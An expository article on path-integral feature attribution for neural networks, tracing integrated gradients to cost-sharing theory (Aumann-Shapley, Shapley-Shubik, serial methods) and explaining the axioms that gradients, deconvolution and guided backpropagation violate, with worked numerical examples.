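# Sensitivity, implementation invariance and the uniqueness of path-integral gradient attributions

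## Background: dividing a network's output among its inputs

An attribution method divides one output of a neural network among the features of the input that produced it, such as the pixels of a photograph, the words of a question or the entries on a loan application. It assigns each feature a number for how much that feature contributed. Developers use these numbers to work out why a model made a mistake. Attributions may also have a legal use. A US lender that turns down an applicant must state its principal reasons, and Shanklin, Němeček and Biega note in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) that researchers have proposed generating those reasons by algorithm when a machine-learning model made the decision.

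One family of methods computes each input's share of the output by integrating the network's rate of change along a path through the space of possible inputs. The best-known of these methods is integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). They argued for it from axioms, general rules that any reasonable division should obey, and claimed that these axioms leave essentially no alternative. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims and proved amended versions.

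### Networks, attributions and baselines

A network can be treated as a function F that takes n numbers, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), and returns one number. If the network has many outputs, such as scores for a thousand kinds of object in a photograph, F is the output being explained. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers from the previous layer and applies a simple nonlinear function to them. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−2) = 0. Its graph has a corner at zero, which causes some difficulty later.

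The partial derivative ∂F/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the output changes when feature i changes slightly and every other feature stays fixed. For F = 3x₁ + 2x₂, the partial derivatives are 3 and 2 everywhere, and most people would attribute 3 of the output at (1, 1) to the first feature and 2 to the second. The output of F = x₁x₂ is harder to divide. Its partial derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂, so the effect of changing x₁ depends on the value of x₂. At (1, 1) the output is 1, and setting either feature to 0 reduces it to 0.

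Measuring a feature's contribution also requires a point of comparison. Sundararajan and colleagues observe that when people blame something for an outcome, they implicitly compare that outcome with what would have happened without it. They represent this absence with a baseline input x′, such as an all-black image or a vector of zeros, preferably one for which the network's output is close to zero. An attribution is a vector (A₁, …, Aₙ), where Aᵢ is feature i's contribution to the output at x, relative to x′.

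Attributions are relative to a baseline, so two baselines can give different attributions that are both correct. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, illustrate this with the product x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). If the baseline is (0, 0), both features differ from their baseline values, and integrated gradients splits the credit evenly between them. If the baseline is (1, 0), only the second feature differs, so it gets all the credit.

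### The difficulty of testing attributions

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms to choose between attribution methods because, with every empirical test they could think of, a bad result might come from the altered data, the model or the attribution method, and they could not tell which. One such test deletes the pixels that a method ranks highest and measures how far the network's score falls. However, the damaged picture may be unlike anything the network saw in training, and the score may fall for that reason alone. Another test checks whether the credited pixels lie inside a human-drawn box around the object, but the network may really be using the surroundings, such as the leaf under a butterfly.

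The difficulty remains nine years later. Akter et al. (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, treat deletion tests as complementary evidence only, because the outcome depends on the replacement values, how the tester divides the image into regions, and the order of removal. Some tests also first apply a cut-off to turn the map of scores into a binary mask. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) reports that on skin images, the choice of cut-off alone was enough to produce contradictory rankings of seven methods.

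Reasonable criteria can also conflict with each other. Shanklin and colleagues compare three common ones and show that any two of them can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Two of the three are sufficiency and comprehensiveness. A set of features does well on sufficiency if the score stays high when all other features are removed, and well on comprehensiveness if removing the set makes the score fall a long way. These two conflict in a simple example, F = 0.4x₁ + 0.6x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), where the output is 1 and a feature is removed by setting it to 0.

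- Feature 1 alone keeps the output at 0.4, while feature 2 alone gives 0. Sufficiency prefers feature 1.
- Removing feature 1 costs 0.4, while removing feature 2 costs 0.6. Comprehensiveness prefers feature 2.

Attribution methods can be tested on artificial data for which the right answer is known. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) tested nine methods this way in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* and found none that was consistently faithful. On tabular data with three features, the size of the partial derivatives at the input had a similarity score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement, and integrated gradients scored 0.64. On simple black-and-white images, both scored about 0.38.

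These reference answers also rest on a choice. In the basic form of the framework, a component's true importance is the fall in output when the experimenter removes it. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1), if removing a feature means setting it to 0, each feature has an importance of 1, so the importances add up to 2 while the output is only 1. Requiring contributions to add up to the output therefore means using a different definition of contribution from the test's. Sarpong and Commey make the general point that there is no ground-truth attribution to measure against.

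### Crediting small changes along a path

Path methods go from the baseline to the input in short steps, because small changes in the output are easier to divide among the features than large ones. At each step, each feature gets credit equal to the output's partial derivative with respect to that feature times the change in the feature. A feature's attribution is the sum of its credits over the whole path.

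For F = x₁x₂, a step from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.51, 0.51) raises the output from 0.25 to 0.2601, a change of 0.0101. Both partial derivatives are 0.5 at the start of the step and both features move by 0.01, so each feature is assigned 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. That leaves 0.0001 unassigned. In general, a diagonal step that moves each feature by h leaves h² unassigned. Going from (0, 0) to (1, 1) takes 1/h such steps, so the total unassigned is h, which approaches zero as the steps shrink.

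The limit of this procedure is what mathematicians call a line integral. Formally, a path is a continuous, piecewise smooth function γ with γ(0) = x′ and γ(1) = x, where t runs from 0 to 1 and γ(t) is the position at time t. The path attribution of feature i is

Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(γ(t)) · γᵢ′(t) dt,

where γᵢ′(t) is the speed at which feature i is moving. Only the route matters, not the pace: walking the diagonal as (t², t²) gives the same attributions as walking it as (t, t).

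Integrated gradients (IG) is the case where the path is the straight line γ(t) = x′ + t(x − x′). Each feature then moves at the constant speed xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which comes out of the integral:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 evaluations of the gradient (the list of all partial derivatives) are usually enough. For x₁x₂, their sum gives 0.525 with 20 steps and 0.5017 with 300; the exact value is 0.5.

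Different paths between the same two points can give different attributions. The function is still F = x₁x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), so ∂F/∂x₁ = x₂ and ∂F/∂x₂ = x₁.

On the straight line (t, t), both partial derivatives equal t and both speeds are 1, so each feature gets ∫₀¹ t dt = 1/2. On the curve (t, t²), the first feature gets ∫₀¹ t² dt = 1/3. The second moves at speed 2t and its partial derivative is x₁ = t, so it gets ∫₀¹ t · 2t dt = 2/3. If x₁ instead moves all the way to 1 before x₂ leaves 0, the output stays at 0 during the first move, so the first feature gets 0 and the second gets the entire increase.

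| Path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (t, t) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Curve (t, t²) | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| x₁ first, then x₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

*Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) explains the pattern by drawing the path in the unit square, with x₁ on the horizontal axis. The credit to x₁ is the area under the path, and the credit to x₂ is the area above it. The two areas always sum to 1, but a path can divide the square in any proportion. For instance, the curve (t, tᵖ) gives x₁ a share of 1/(p + 1), which can take any value strictly between 0 and 1 depending on the choice of p > 0. With a product, the feature that moves later gets more credit because the other has already increased.

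### Three properties that every path shares

Completeness means that the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. Path attributions have this property when F is smooth, meaning that its partial derivatives exist and are continuous. Adding the integrals for all the features gives a single integral, and by the chain rule its integrand is the rate at which F(γ(t)) changes with t. Integrating that rate from t = 0 to t = 1 gives F(x) − F(x′).

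Linearity means that the attribution of a weighted sum of models, aF + bG, is a times the attribution of F plus b times the attribution of G. Path attributions are linear because derivatives and integrals are.

A dummy is a feature that F does not depend on, and the dummy property is that such a feature gets zero credit. The partial derivative of F with respect to a dummy is zero everywhere, so the dummy gets zero credit at every step along the path.

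The formula also uses only F, not the details of how a network computes it, so two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions (implementation invariance, in the 2017 paper's terms).

ReLU networks are not smooth, so a proof of completeness for them has to allow for points where the derivative does not exist. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues stated completeness for functions that are continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas object that this condition is too weak, even with a single feature. Cantor's staircase function rises continuously from 0 to 1, but its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the derivative gives 0 instead of 1. Lerma and Lucas instead prove completeness for Lipschitz functions, whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance the input moves, provided that F is also differentiable at almost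 every point of the path itself.

That further condition can fail even for a very small network. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) gives the example of max(x₁, x₂), which equals ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂. The straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) runs along the corner of the function, where the partial derivatives do not exist, so IG has no value. It cannot be inferred from nearby inputs either, since IG gives (1, 0) at the input (1, 0.9) and (0, 1) at (0.9, 1).

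### Monotone paths, ensembles and uniqueness theorems

A path is monotone if no feature reverses direction between its baseline value and its input value. All three paths in the table are monotone. A path that carries x₁ past 1 and then brings it back would be non-monotone. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) points out that non-monotone paths also satisfy completeness, linearity and dummy. The short proofs above do not depend on the direction of travel, so they apply to these paths too.

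An ensemble of paths is a weighted average of path attributions, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. If there are infinitely many paths, a probability distribution over paths replaces the weights. The weights may depend on the input and the baseline but not on F. Averaging preserves all three properties, so ensembles satisfy them too.

An ensemble of paths can match IG on one function and differ from it on another. One such ensemble averages the attributions from two paths that change one feature at a time, one starting with x₁ and the other with x₂. For x₁x₂, the paths give (0, 1) and (1, 0), which average to (1/2, 1/2), the same as IG. For x₁²x₂, both paths give the same attributions as before, so the average is still (1/2, 1/2), but IG gives (2/3, 1/3).

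Many methods therefore satisfy completeness, linearity and dummy together. A uniqueness theorem proves that only one method, or one family of methods, satisfies a given list of axioms. Such a theorem always applies to a particular class of functions and a particular class of methods, and its strength depends on both.

Whether the axioms determine a unique attribution depends on the class of functions. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, show that completeness and dummy alone determine the attribution of any function of a single feature, because dummy gives every other feature zero and completeness then assigns the whole change to the remaining one. Adding linearity extends this result to any sum of one-feature functions, such as x₁² + 3x₂. If the class also includes x₁x₂, the three axioms no longer determine a unique attribution, as the table shows.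 Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that completeness and dummy are too restrictive. Their result also implies that methods that satisfy all three axioms can disagree only about interactions between features.

The class of methods matters just as much. If the only candidates are the three paths in the table, and the extra requirement is that x₁ and x₂ get equal credit for x₁x₂, then the straight line is the unique answer. If averages of paths are also allowed, the answer is no longer unique, because the average of the two one-at-a-time paths also meets the requirement.

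Both classes are easy to overlook when a theorem moves from one field to another. The 2017 uniqueness claim for path methods relied on a theorem from the economics of cost sharing, where a larger demand never lowers the total cost and nobody's share is negative. A network's output, however, can fall as a feature increases, and its attributions can be negative.

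## Path methods in the economics of cost sharing, 1974 to 2011

In a cost-sharing problem, n parties demand amounts x₁ to xₙ of goods that one producer makes jointly, at a total cost of C(x₁, …, xₙ). One party's effect on the cost usually depends on what the others demand, so there is no obvious way to divide the cost. A cost-sharing method takes the cost function and the demands and returns one share per party, with the shares adding up to the total cost. In attribution terms, the parties are the features, their demands are the input, zero demand is the baseline, and the requirement that the shares add up to the total cost is completeness.

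Samet and Tauman (1982) mention in *The Determination of Marginal Cost Prices under a Set of Axioms* that Billera, Heath and Raanan proposed one such method for setting telephone rates, and that Cornell University adopted it for its internal telephone bills.

The theorems in this field rest on assumptions that networks do not always meet. One is that C(0) = 0, meaning there is no fixed cost. *An Axiomatic Approach to the Allocation of a Fixed Cost Through Prices* points out that the usual axioms contradict each other without this assumption. If the cost is 5 whatever anyone demands, every party is a dummy and pays nothing, yet the shares must add up to 5. Attribution avoids this problem by dividing only the change from F(x′) to F(x).

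Economists also usually assume that C is continuously differentiable. Their assumption that C never falls when a demand rises motivates their assumption that no share is negative. If extra demand can never reduce the cost, there is no reason to pay anyone for demanding more.

### Three methods as paths

Three well-known methods follow paths from zero demand to the actual demands and differ only in the route. If two parties demand 1 and 3 units and the cost function is C = (x₁ + x₂)³, the total cost is 4³ = 64, and the four successive units cost 1, 7, 19 and 37.

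The Aumann-Shapley method follows the straight line, so both demands grow in proportion. This is integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. At the point (t, 3t), both partial derivatives are 3(4t)² = 48t², which integrates to 16. Party 1 therefore pays 16 for its one unit, and party 2 pays 3 × 16 = 48.

The method takes its name from a 1974 book by Aumann and Shapley on games with a continuum of players. It extends the Shapley value, a game theory rule in which players join in random order and each gets the average change in the total when it joins. *On the Discrete Version of the Aumann-Shapley Cost-Sharing Method* (2005) gives a version for whole-number demands, which treats every unit of every good as a separate player. In the example, the four units are interchangeable, so each costs 64/4 = 16, as before.

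The Shapley-Shubik method treats each party as one player, however much it demands. In *The Cooperative Form, the Value and the Allocation of Joint Costs*, Shubik (1984) traces the idea of reinterpreting Shapley's axioms to a suggestion he made in 1962. The method raises one demand at a time, from zero to its full amount, and averages each party's added cost over all possible orders. If party 1 goes first, it pays 1 and party 2 pays 63. If party 2 goes first, it pays 27 and party 1 pays 37. The method therefore charges party 1 the average of its two amounts, 19, and party 2 the average of its two, 45.

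The two methods are closely related. If each demand rises in many small steps, taken in random order, most of the resulting paths stay near the straight line, so for well-behaved functions the average of their cost shares approaches the Aumann-Shapley shares as the steps shrink (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011, *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*).

In serial cost sharing, all parties' quantities rise at the same rate, and each stops when it reaches that party's demand. The two parties first rise together from (0, 0) to (1, 1), which costs 8, and they pay 4 each. Party 2 then continues alone to 3 units and pays the remaining 56, for a total of 60. This protects small users when each extra unit costs more than the last, because they do not pay for the expensive units that only large users want.

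| Method | Path | Party 1 pays | Party 2 pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aumann-Shapley | Straight line | 16 | 48 |
| Shapley-Shubik | Average over both one-at-a-time orders | 19 | 45 |
| Serial | Equal rates until each demand is met | 4 | 60 |

### Friedman's representation theorem

All three methods are ensembles of monotone paths, so they satisfy full division, dummy and additivity (linearity for sums such as C₁ + C₂). Friedman (2004) gave a direct proof of the converse in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing*, showing that every cost-sharing method satisfying these axioms is such an ensemble. Friedman had already stated the result in a 1997 Rutgers University working paper, noting there that the ensemble may have to average over infinitely many paths.

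The idea of the proof is easiest to see with whole-number demands. Suppose that two parties demand one unit each, and consider four simple cost functions:

- "First" costs 1 whenever party 1 gets its unit. Party 2 is a dummy, so party 1 pays 1.
- "Second" costs 1 whenever party 2 gets its unit. Party 1 is a dummy, so it pays 0.
- "Both" costs 1 only if both parties get their units. The axioms do not settle this case, so call party 1's share p.
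- "Either" costs 1 if at least one party gets its unit. Since Either + Both = First + Second, additivity makes party 1's share 1 − p.

Every cost function that satisfies the assumptions is a sum of positive multiples of these four. For any such C, party 1's share is therefore

(1 − p) · C(1, 0) + p · (C(1, 1) − C(0, 1)).

C(1, 0) is what party 1 pays if its demand rises first, and C(1, 1) − C(0, 1) is what it pays if its demand rises second. The method thus averages the charges from the two one-at-a-time paths, with weights 1 − p and p.

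This last step requires that neither party's share of "Both" be negative, which means p must lie between 0 and 1. If p were 1.5, the formula would still satisfy additivity, dummy and full division, but the weights would be −0.5 and 1.5. Party 1's share of "Either" would then be −0.5, which no average of monotone paths can produce because the cost never falls.

Moulin and Vohra (2003), in *Characterization of additive cost sharing methods*, build on a theorem by Wang to prove the general whole-number case. They draw a grid of all demand combinations between 0 and x, in which each edge raises one demand by one unit. They show that every additive method with non-negative shares corresponds to one unit of flow through the grid from 0 to x. If the method also satisfies dummy, the party whose demand rises along an edge pays the increase in cost along that edge multiplied by the flow through it.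 Any such flow is a weighted average of paths, which are monotone because every edge points upwards.

The assumption that costs never fall lets Moulin and Vohra build each cost function from positive multiples of functions that jump once from 0 to 1, like the four above. It also keeps the shares of path methods non-negative, as one of the theorem's premises requires.

The dummy axiom is also a substantive choice. Under the proportional method, each party's share of the total cost equals its share of total demand. This gives 16 and 48 in the cubic example, the same as Aumann-Shapley. But if C = x₂² and the demands are again 1 and 3, party 1 pays a quarter of the total cost of 9, although its demand costs nothing to meet. Moulin and Vohra note that people accept this in some settings, such as the mail, where postage is the same for rural and urban letters although their delivery costs differ.

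### What singles out the straight line

Friedman's theorem leaves infinitely many methods, so choosing one takes further axioms. Several economists had already found axioms that single out the Aumann-Shapley method:

- Billera and Heath (1982), in *Allocation of Shared Costs*, proved that exactly one procedure has four desirable properties. In Sun and Sundararajan's restatement, the decisive one is that shares must be proportional to demands whenever the cost depends only on total demand.
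- Mirman and Tauman (1982), in *Demand Compatible Equitable Cost Sharing Prices*, independently reached the same method, with consistency as the decisive axiom. Consistency means that goods with the same effect on cost, such as red and blue cars, have the same price per unit.
- Samet and Tauman showed that full division singles out Aumann-Shapley from a larger family of pricing rules.
- Young (1985), in *Producer Incentives in Cost Allocation*, proved that only one symmetric method satisfies monotonicity in marginal costs, which rewards a product with a lower unit cost if its marginal cost falls everywhere.

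Samet and Tauman show where the straight line comes from, starting with four axioms: additivity, consistency, independence from the units of measurement, and positivity. Positivity requires prices to be non-negative only when the cost function never falls, so the theorem also covers cost functions that can fall.

They prove that under these axioms, the price of good i is always an average of its marginal cost along the straight line,

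priceᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂C/∂xᵢ(tx) dμ(t),

where μ is a non-negative weighting of the points on the line. The weighting is the same for every good and every cost function, but its total need not be 1. A uniform weighting with total 1 gives Aumann-Shapley prices. Putting a weight of 1 on the endpoint t = 1 gives marginal-cost pricing, in which each unit costs the partial derivative at the final demands. In the cubic example that price is 3 × 4² = 48, so the four units bring in 192, three times the actual cost. Full division rules out every weighting except the uniform one.

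The proof starts with a single good, which has only one monotone route from zero to its final amount. Consistency and independence from units then extend the result to any function of a weighted sum of demands, such as (x₁ + x₂)², because such a function treats the goods as a single good. Every polynomial is a combination of powers of weighted sums. For instance,

x₁x₂ = ½[(x₁ + x₂)² − x₁² − x₂²].

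With full division and demands of (1, 1), party 1's shares of the three terms in the brackets are 2, 1 and 0, so its share of x₁x₂ is ½(2 − 1 − 0) = ½. Finally, polynomials can approximate any continuously differentiable function and its derivatives as closely as needed, and positivity ensures that the prices converge too.

These proofs do not cover functions with corners. Haimanko (2001), in *Cost sharing*, points out that real cost functions often have them, for example because a producer switches to a different mix of inputs when that becomes cheaper. He extends the uniqueness result to two classes of such functions. One consists of continuous, piecewise linear functions that never decrease and satisfy C(0) = 0.

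Where the straight line runs along a kink in the cost function, Haimanko's method averages over small random displacements of the line. For max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1), where integrated gradients is undefined, x₁ is larger for half of the displacements and x₂ for the other half, so each party pays ½. ReLU networks are also piecewise linear, but their outputs can decrease when an input increases, so his theorem does not cover them in general.

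### Axioms that cannot all hold together

Friedman and Moulin (1999), in *Three methods to share joint costs or surplus*, compared the three methods directly. Taking additivity and dummy as given, they considered four further axioms:

- **Scale invariance:** changing the unit in which a demand is measured leaves the shares unchanged.
- **Demand monotonicity:** a party that demands more never pays less.
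- **Upper bound for homogeneous goods:** if the goods are interchangeable, there is a cap on each party's share.
- **Average-cost pricing for homogeneous goods:** if the goods are interchangeable, shares are proportional to demands.

Among methods that satisfy additivity and dummy, only the random-order methods satisfy both scale invariance and demand monotonicity. These methods average over the one-at-a-time orders with any fixed weights, and Shapley-Shubik is the one that treats all parties alike. Only serial cost sharing satisfies both demand monotonicity and the upper bound, and only Aumann-Shapley satisfies both scale invariance and average-cost pricing. No other pair of these four axioms is compatible with additivity and dummy, so Shapley-Shubik, serial cost sharing and Aumann-Shapley each satisfy two of the four and violate the other two.

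| Method | Scale invariance | Demand monotonicity | Upper bound | Average-cost pricing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aumann-Shapley | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Shapley-Shubik | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Serial | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The cubic example shows most of these conflicts. Average-cost pricing requires party 1 to pay exactly 16, and only Aumann-Shapley gives this share. A natural cap on party 1's share is 2³ = 8, the total cost if everyone demanded as little as party 1 does. Serial cost sharing gives 4, which is below the cap, but the other two methods exceed it. No method can therefore satisfy both average-cost pricing and the cap.

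Serial cost sharing violates scale invariance because its shares depend on the units used to measure each good. If party 2's good is measured in packs of three, the demands become (1, 1) and the cost function becomes (x₁ + 3x₂)³, but the actual quantities and their total cost stay the same. Raising both demands at the same rate now follows the straight line from the origin to (1, 1), so the serial shares change from (4, 60) to (16, 48).

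The Aumann-Shapley method's failure of demand monotonicity is more surprising. Let C = x₂ · h(x₁), where h(x₁) = 2x₁ − x₁² up to x₁ = 1, and h(x₁) = 1 from there on. Party 2 demands 3 units. If party 1 demands 1 unit, the total cost is 3 and party 1 pays

∫₀¹ 3t · (2 − 2t) dt = 1.

If party 1 demands 2 units, the total cost is still 3, but party 1 pays only ½. Only its first unit affects the cost, and that unit is cheaper because, on the new straight line, party 1 receives it while party 2's demand is still less than half met. Under the other two methods, party 1 still pays the same amount as before, 1½ under Shapley-Shubik and ⅓ under serial cost sharing.

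The choice between the methods depends on which violations are acceptable in the application. A telephone company might worry about customers who can lower their bills by making more calls. Scale invariance matters more when the quantities have unrelated units, as features of a network often do.

### From sharing costs to attributing changes

Sun and Sundararajan brought this framework to attribution, the problem of explaining why a quantity changed between two dates or differs from a benchmark. For example, an advertiser's spending is the number of clicks times the average cost per click, and the advertiser may want to know how much of a change in spending came from each factor. Sundararajan was later first author on the 2017 paper on integrated gradients.

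One of their examples is a firm's spending on a foreign good, which is the amount bought times the price times the exchange rate. The amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86, from 4 to 90. Multiplying each change by the partial derivative at the final values gives 18, 82.5 and 30, which add up to 130.5. The straight-line path gives about 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1, which add up to 86.

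This setting differs from cost sharing in two ways. The variables can start anywhere, not only at zero, and the function can decrease. Sun and Sundararajan reject solving one cost-sharing problem for the final values and another for the initial values, then subtracting, because this amounts to going from the initial values back to zero and then up to the final values. For the function x₁x₂ and a change from (1, 1) to (1, 2), subtracting gives (1, 1) − (½, ½) = (½, ½), which credits x₁ with half of the change even though x₁ stayed the same. The straight line between the two points gives (0, 1).

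They also had a reason to look for a different kind of uniqueness theorem. Results like Friedman and Moulin's identify the only method that satisfies certain axioms for all cost functions. But an analyst who knows the cost function needs an answer only for that function, and several methods may satisfy the axioms for it. For example, when marginal costs are increasing, the Aumann-Shapley method satisfies all the axioms that single out Shapley-Shubik when all cost functions are considered.

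Sun and Sundararajan therefore studied only multilinear functions, which are sums of products in which no variable has a power above 1, such as x₁x₂ + 4x₂x₃. Their proof narrows the possible methods in three steps.

1. They require additivity, a slightly stronger form of dummy, and conditional nonnegativity, which means that a variable gets no negative credit for rising if the function never falls in that variable between the initial and final values. For multilinear functions, this leaves only weighted averages of the one-at-a-time orders. The weights may depend on the initial and final values.
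2. They add affine scale invariance, under which switching a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes nothing. The weights must then be the same for all initial and final values.
3. They add anonymity, under which relabelling the variables changes nothing. The weights must then be equal, which gives the Shapley-Shubik method.

The first step implies that, for a multilinear function, even a curved path gives the same attributions as some weighted average of paths that raise one variable at a time. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1), the curve (t, t²) gives (1/3, 2/3), as does putting a weight of 2/3 on raising x₁ first and 1/3 on raising x₂ first.

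The Aumann-Shapley method also satisfies all of these axioms, so the two methods must coincide on multilinear functions. They still coincide when functions of a single variable, such as x₁³, are added to a multilinear function. Sun and Sundararajan prove that such sums are the only functions on which the two methods coincide for all initial and final values.

The cubic cost function falls outside this class. At demands (1, 3), its terms x₁³, 3x₁²x₂, 3x₁x₂² and x₂³ equal 1, 9, 27 and 27. Both methods assign x₁³ to party 1 and x₂³ to party 2, so they differ only on the mixed terms. Shapley-Shubik splits each mixed term equally, while Aumann-Shapley assigns party 1 6 of the 9 and 9 of the 27. Party 1's total share is therefore 19 under Shapley-Shubik and 16 under Aumann-Shapley.

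The theorem covers only multilinear functions and sums of one-variable functions, so it does not single out the straight line for a general neural network. Sun and Sundararajan suspected that a version of Friedman's theorem also held for attribution, but they did not prove one or need it for their results. The 2017 uniqueness claim for path methods did depend on such a version.

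## Gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT, and the axioms they break, 2013 to 2017

Machine-learning researchers came to attribution from linear models, not from cost sharing. In a linear model, each feature's coefficient times its value is a natural share of the output. A deep network has no such coefficients, and the nearest substitute is the gradient at the input. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used this gradient to rank the pixels of a photograph. They computed the derivative of a class's score with respect to every pixel and displayed the absolute values as a map. A large value means that a small change to that pixel would have a large effect on the score.

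Between 2013 and 2016, other researchers proposed four related methods: deconvolution, guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT. Sundararajan and colleagues argued in 2017 that the gradient and these four methods each break one of two axioms, sensitivity(a) or implementation invariance, and that integrated gradients satisfies both.

### Saturation and sensitivity(a)

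The gradient describes the function only in the immediate neighbourhood of the input. If the output has levelled off there, the gradient is zero, however much the feature did to raise the output in the first place. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one feature and one ReLU:

s(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

This function equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. The output rises from 0 at the baseline x = 0 to 1 at the input x = 2, and x is the only variable that changes. But the derivative at 2 is 0, so the gradient assigns x an attribution of 0. Multiplying the gradient by the input also gives 0, because 2 × 0 = 0.

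Integrated gradients averages the derivative along the line from 0 to 2 and multiplies the average by the change in x. The derivative is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so x receives an attribution of 2 × ½ = 1.

Sensitivity(a) states this complaint as an axiom. If the input and the baseline differ in exactly one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero attribution. The gradient breaks this axiom in the example above. IG satisfies it whenever completeness holds, because the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. Unchanged features therefore get zero, and the changed feature gets the whole difference in output. The 2017 paper derives sensitivity(a) from completeness alone, but the argument also needs unchanged features to get zero. A method that always gave the whole difference to the first feature would be complete but would still break sensitivity(a).

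Saturation also occurs in large networks. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, a forerunner of the 2017 paper, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) measured it in a 22-layer image classifier. They took thirty random photographs, brightened each one gradually from black to full intensity, and recorded the score of the winning class. All thirty curves flattened, most of them by the time the picture reached a fifth of its brightness. The scores flattened even before the classifier's last step, which squeezes them into the range from 0 to 1 and could cause flattening by itself. The activity of the intermediate layers flattened too.

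One of their photographs shows a reflex camera, which the network recognised with a score of 0.9938. Most of the pixels with large gradients were to the left of the camera or above it. When the researchers blacked out those regions, the score rose slightly, to 0.9966, so the network could recognise the camera without them.

Removing features one at a time can fail in the same way. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives a two-feature version of the example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The output is 1 and stays at 1 if only one feature is returned to 0. The gradient and one-at-a-time removal therefore both give each feature zero, although the two features together raised the output from 0 to 1. Sensitivity(a) does not apply, because two features differ from the baseline, but completeness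 does, and it requires the attributions to sum to 1. IG gives each feature ½.

### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

Backpropagation computes the gradient by running the network forwards and then working backwards from the output, starting with a score of 1. Each connection multiplies the score by its weight, and each unit adds up the scores that reach it from above. A ReLU has slope 1 for positive inputs and slope 0 for negative ones, so it passes the score back only if its input was positive during the forward run.

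Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, worked backwards by a different rule. They wanted to see which pattern in a photograph had excited a particular unit inside the network. Their method, deconvolution, starts from that unit's activity and retraces the layers in three steps:

1. Some layers keep only the largest value in each small region of the image, an operation known as max pooling. Deconvolution puts the signal back where that largest value was.
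2. It sets all negative values to zero. The activities that it tries to reconstruct come out of ReLUs and are never negative, so Zeiler and Fergus wanted the reconstruction to be non-negative too.
3. It applies the layer's weights in reverse.

Simonyan and colleagues showed that deconvolution differs from backpropagation only at the ReLUs. Backpropagation blocks a score if the ReLU's input was negative on the forward run, and deconvolution blocks it if the score itself is negative. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which blocks a score in either case. It produced recognisable images for the higher layers of their network, which had no max pooling, while deconvolution did not.

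*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) sets out the three rules in a common notation. Let z be the ReLU's input on the forward run and S the score that arrives from above:

| Method | Score that leaves the ReLU |
|---|---|
| Gradient | S if z > 0, otherwise 0 |
| Deconvolution | S if S > 0, otherwise 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | S if z > 0 and S > 0, otherwise 0 |

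A negative score belongs to a unit that lowers the output. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation discard such scores, which can leave a feature with no attribution even though the output depends on it. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with the network

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)).

At the input (3, 1), the output is ReLU(3 − 1 − 1) = 1. At the baseline (3, 0) it is ReLU(3 − 1 − 0) = 2. Only x₂ differs between the two, so sensitivity(a) requires a nonzero attribution for x₂. The backward pass goes as follows:

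1. The score at the output is 1. The outer ReLU is on and the score is positive, so all three methods let it through.
2. ReLU(x₁) enters the sum with weight 1 and gets a score of 1. ReLU(x₂) enters with weight −1 and gets a score of −1.
3. Since x₂ is positive, the gradient method lets the −1 through. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation replace it with 0.

The gradient is therefore (1, −1), while the other two methods give (1, 0). They also assign zero to x₂ at every other input, because the score that reaches ReLU(x₂) is never positive. For the same reason, they assign zero to x everywhere in the saturation example, even at x = ½, where the output still increases with x.

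The main text of the 2017 paper gives a different explanation, that both methods stop at ReLUs that are off at the input. This is true of guided backpropagation but not of deconvolution, which ignores the ReLU's input. The example in the paper's appendix depends only on the sign of the score, so it applies to both methods.

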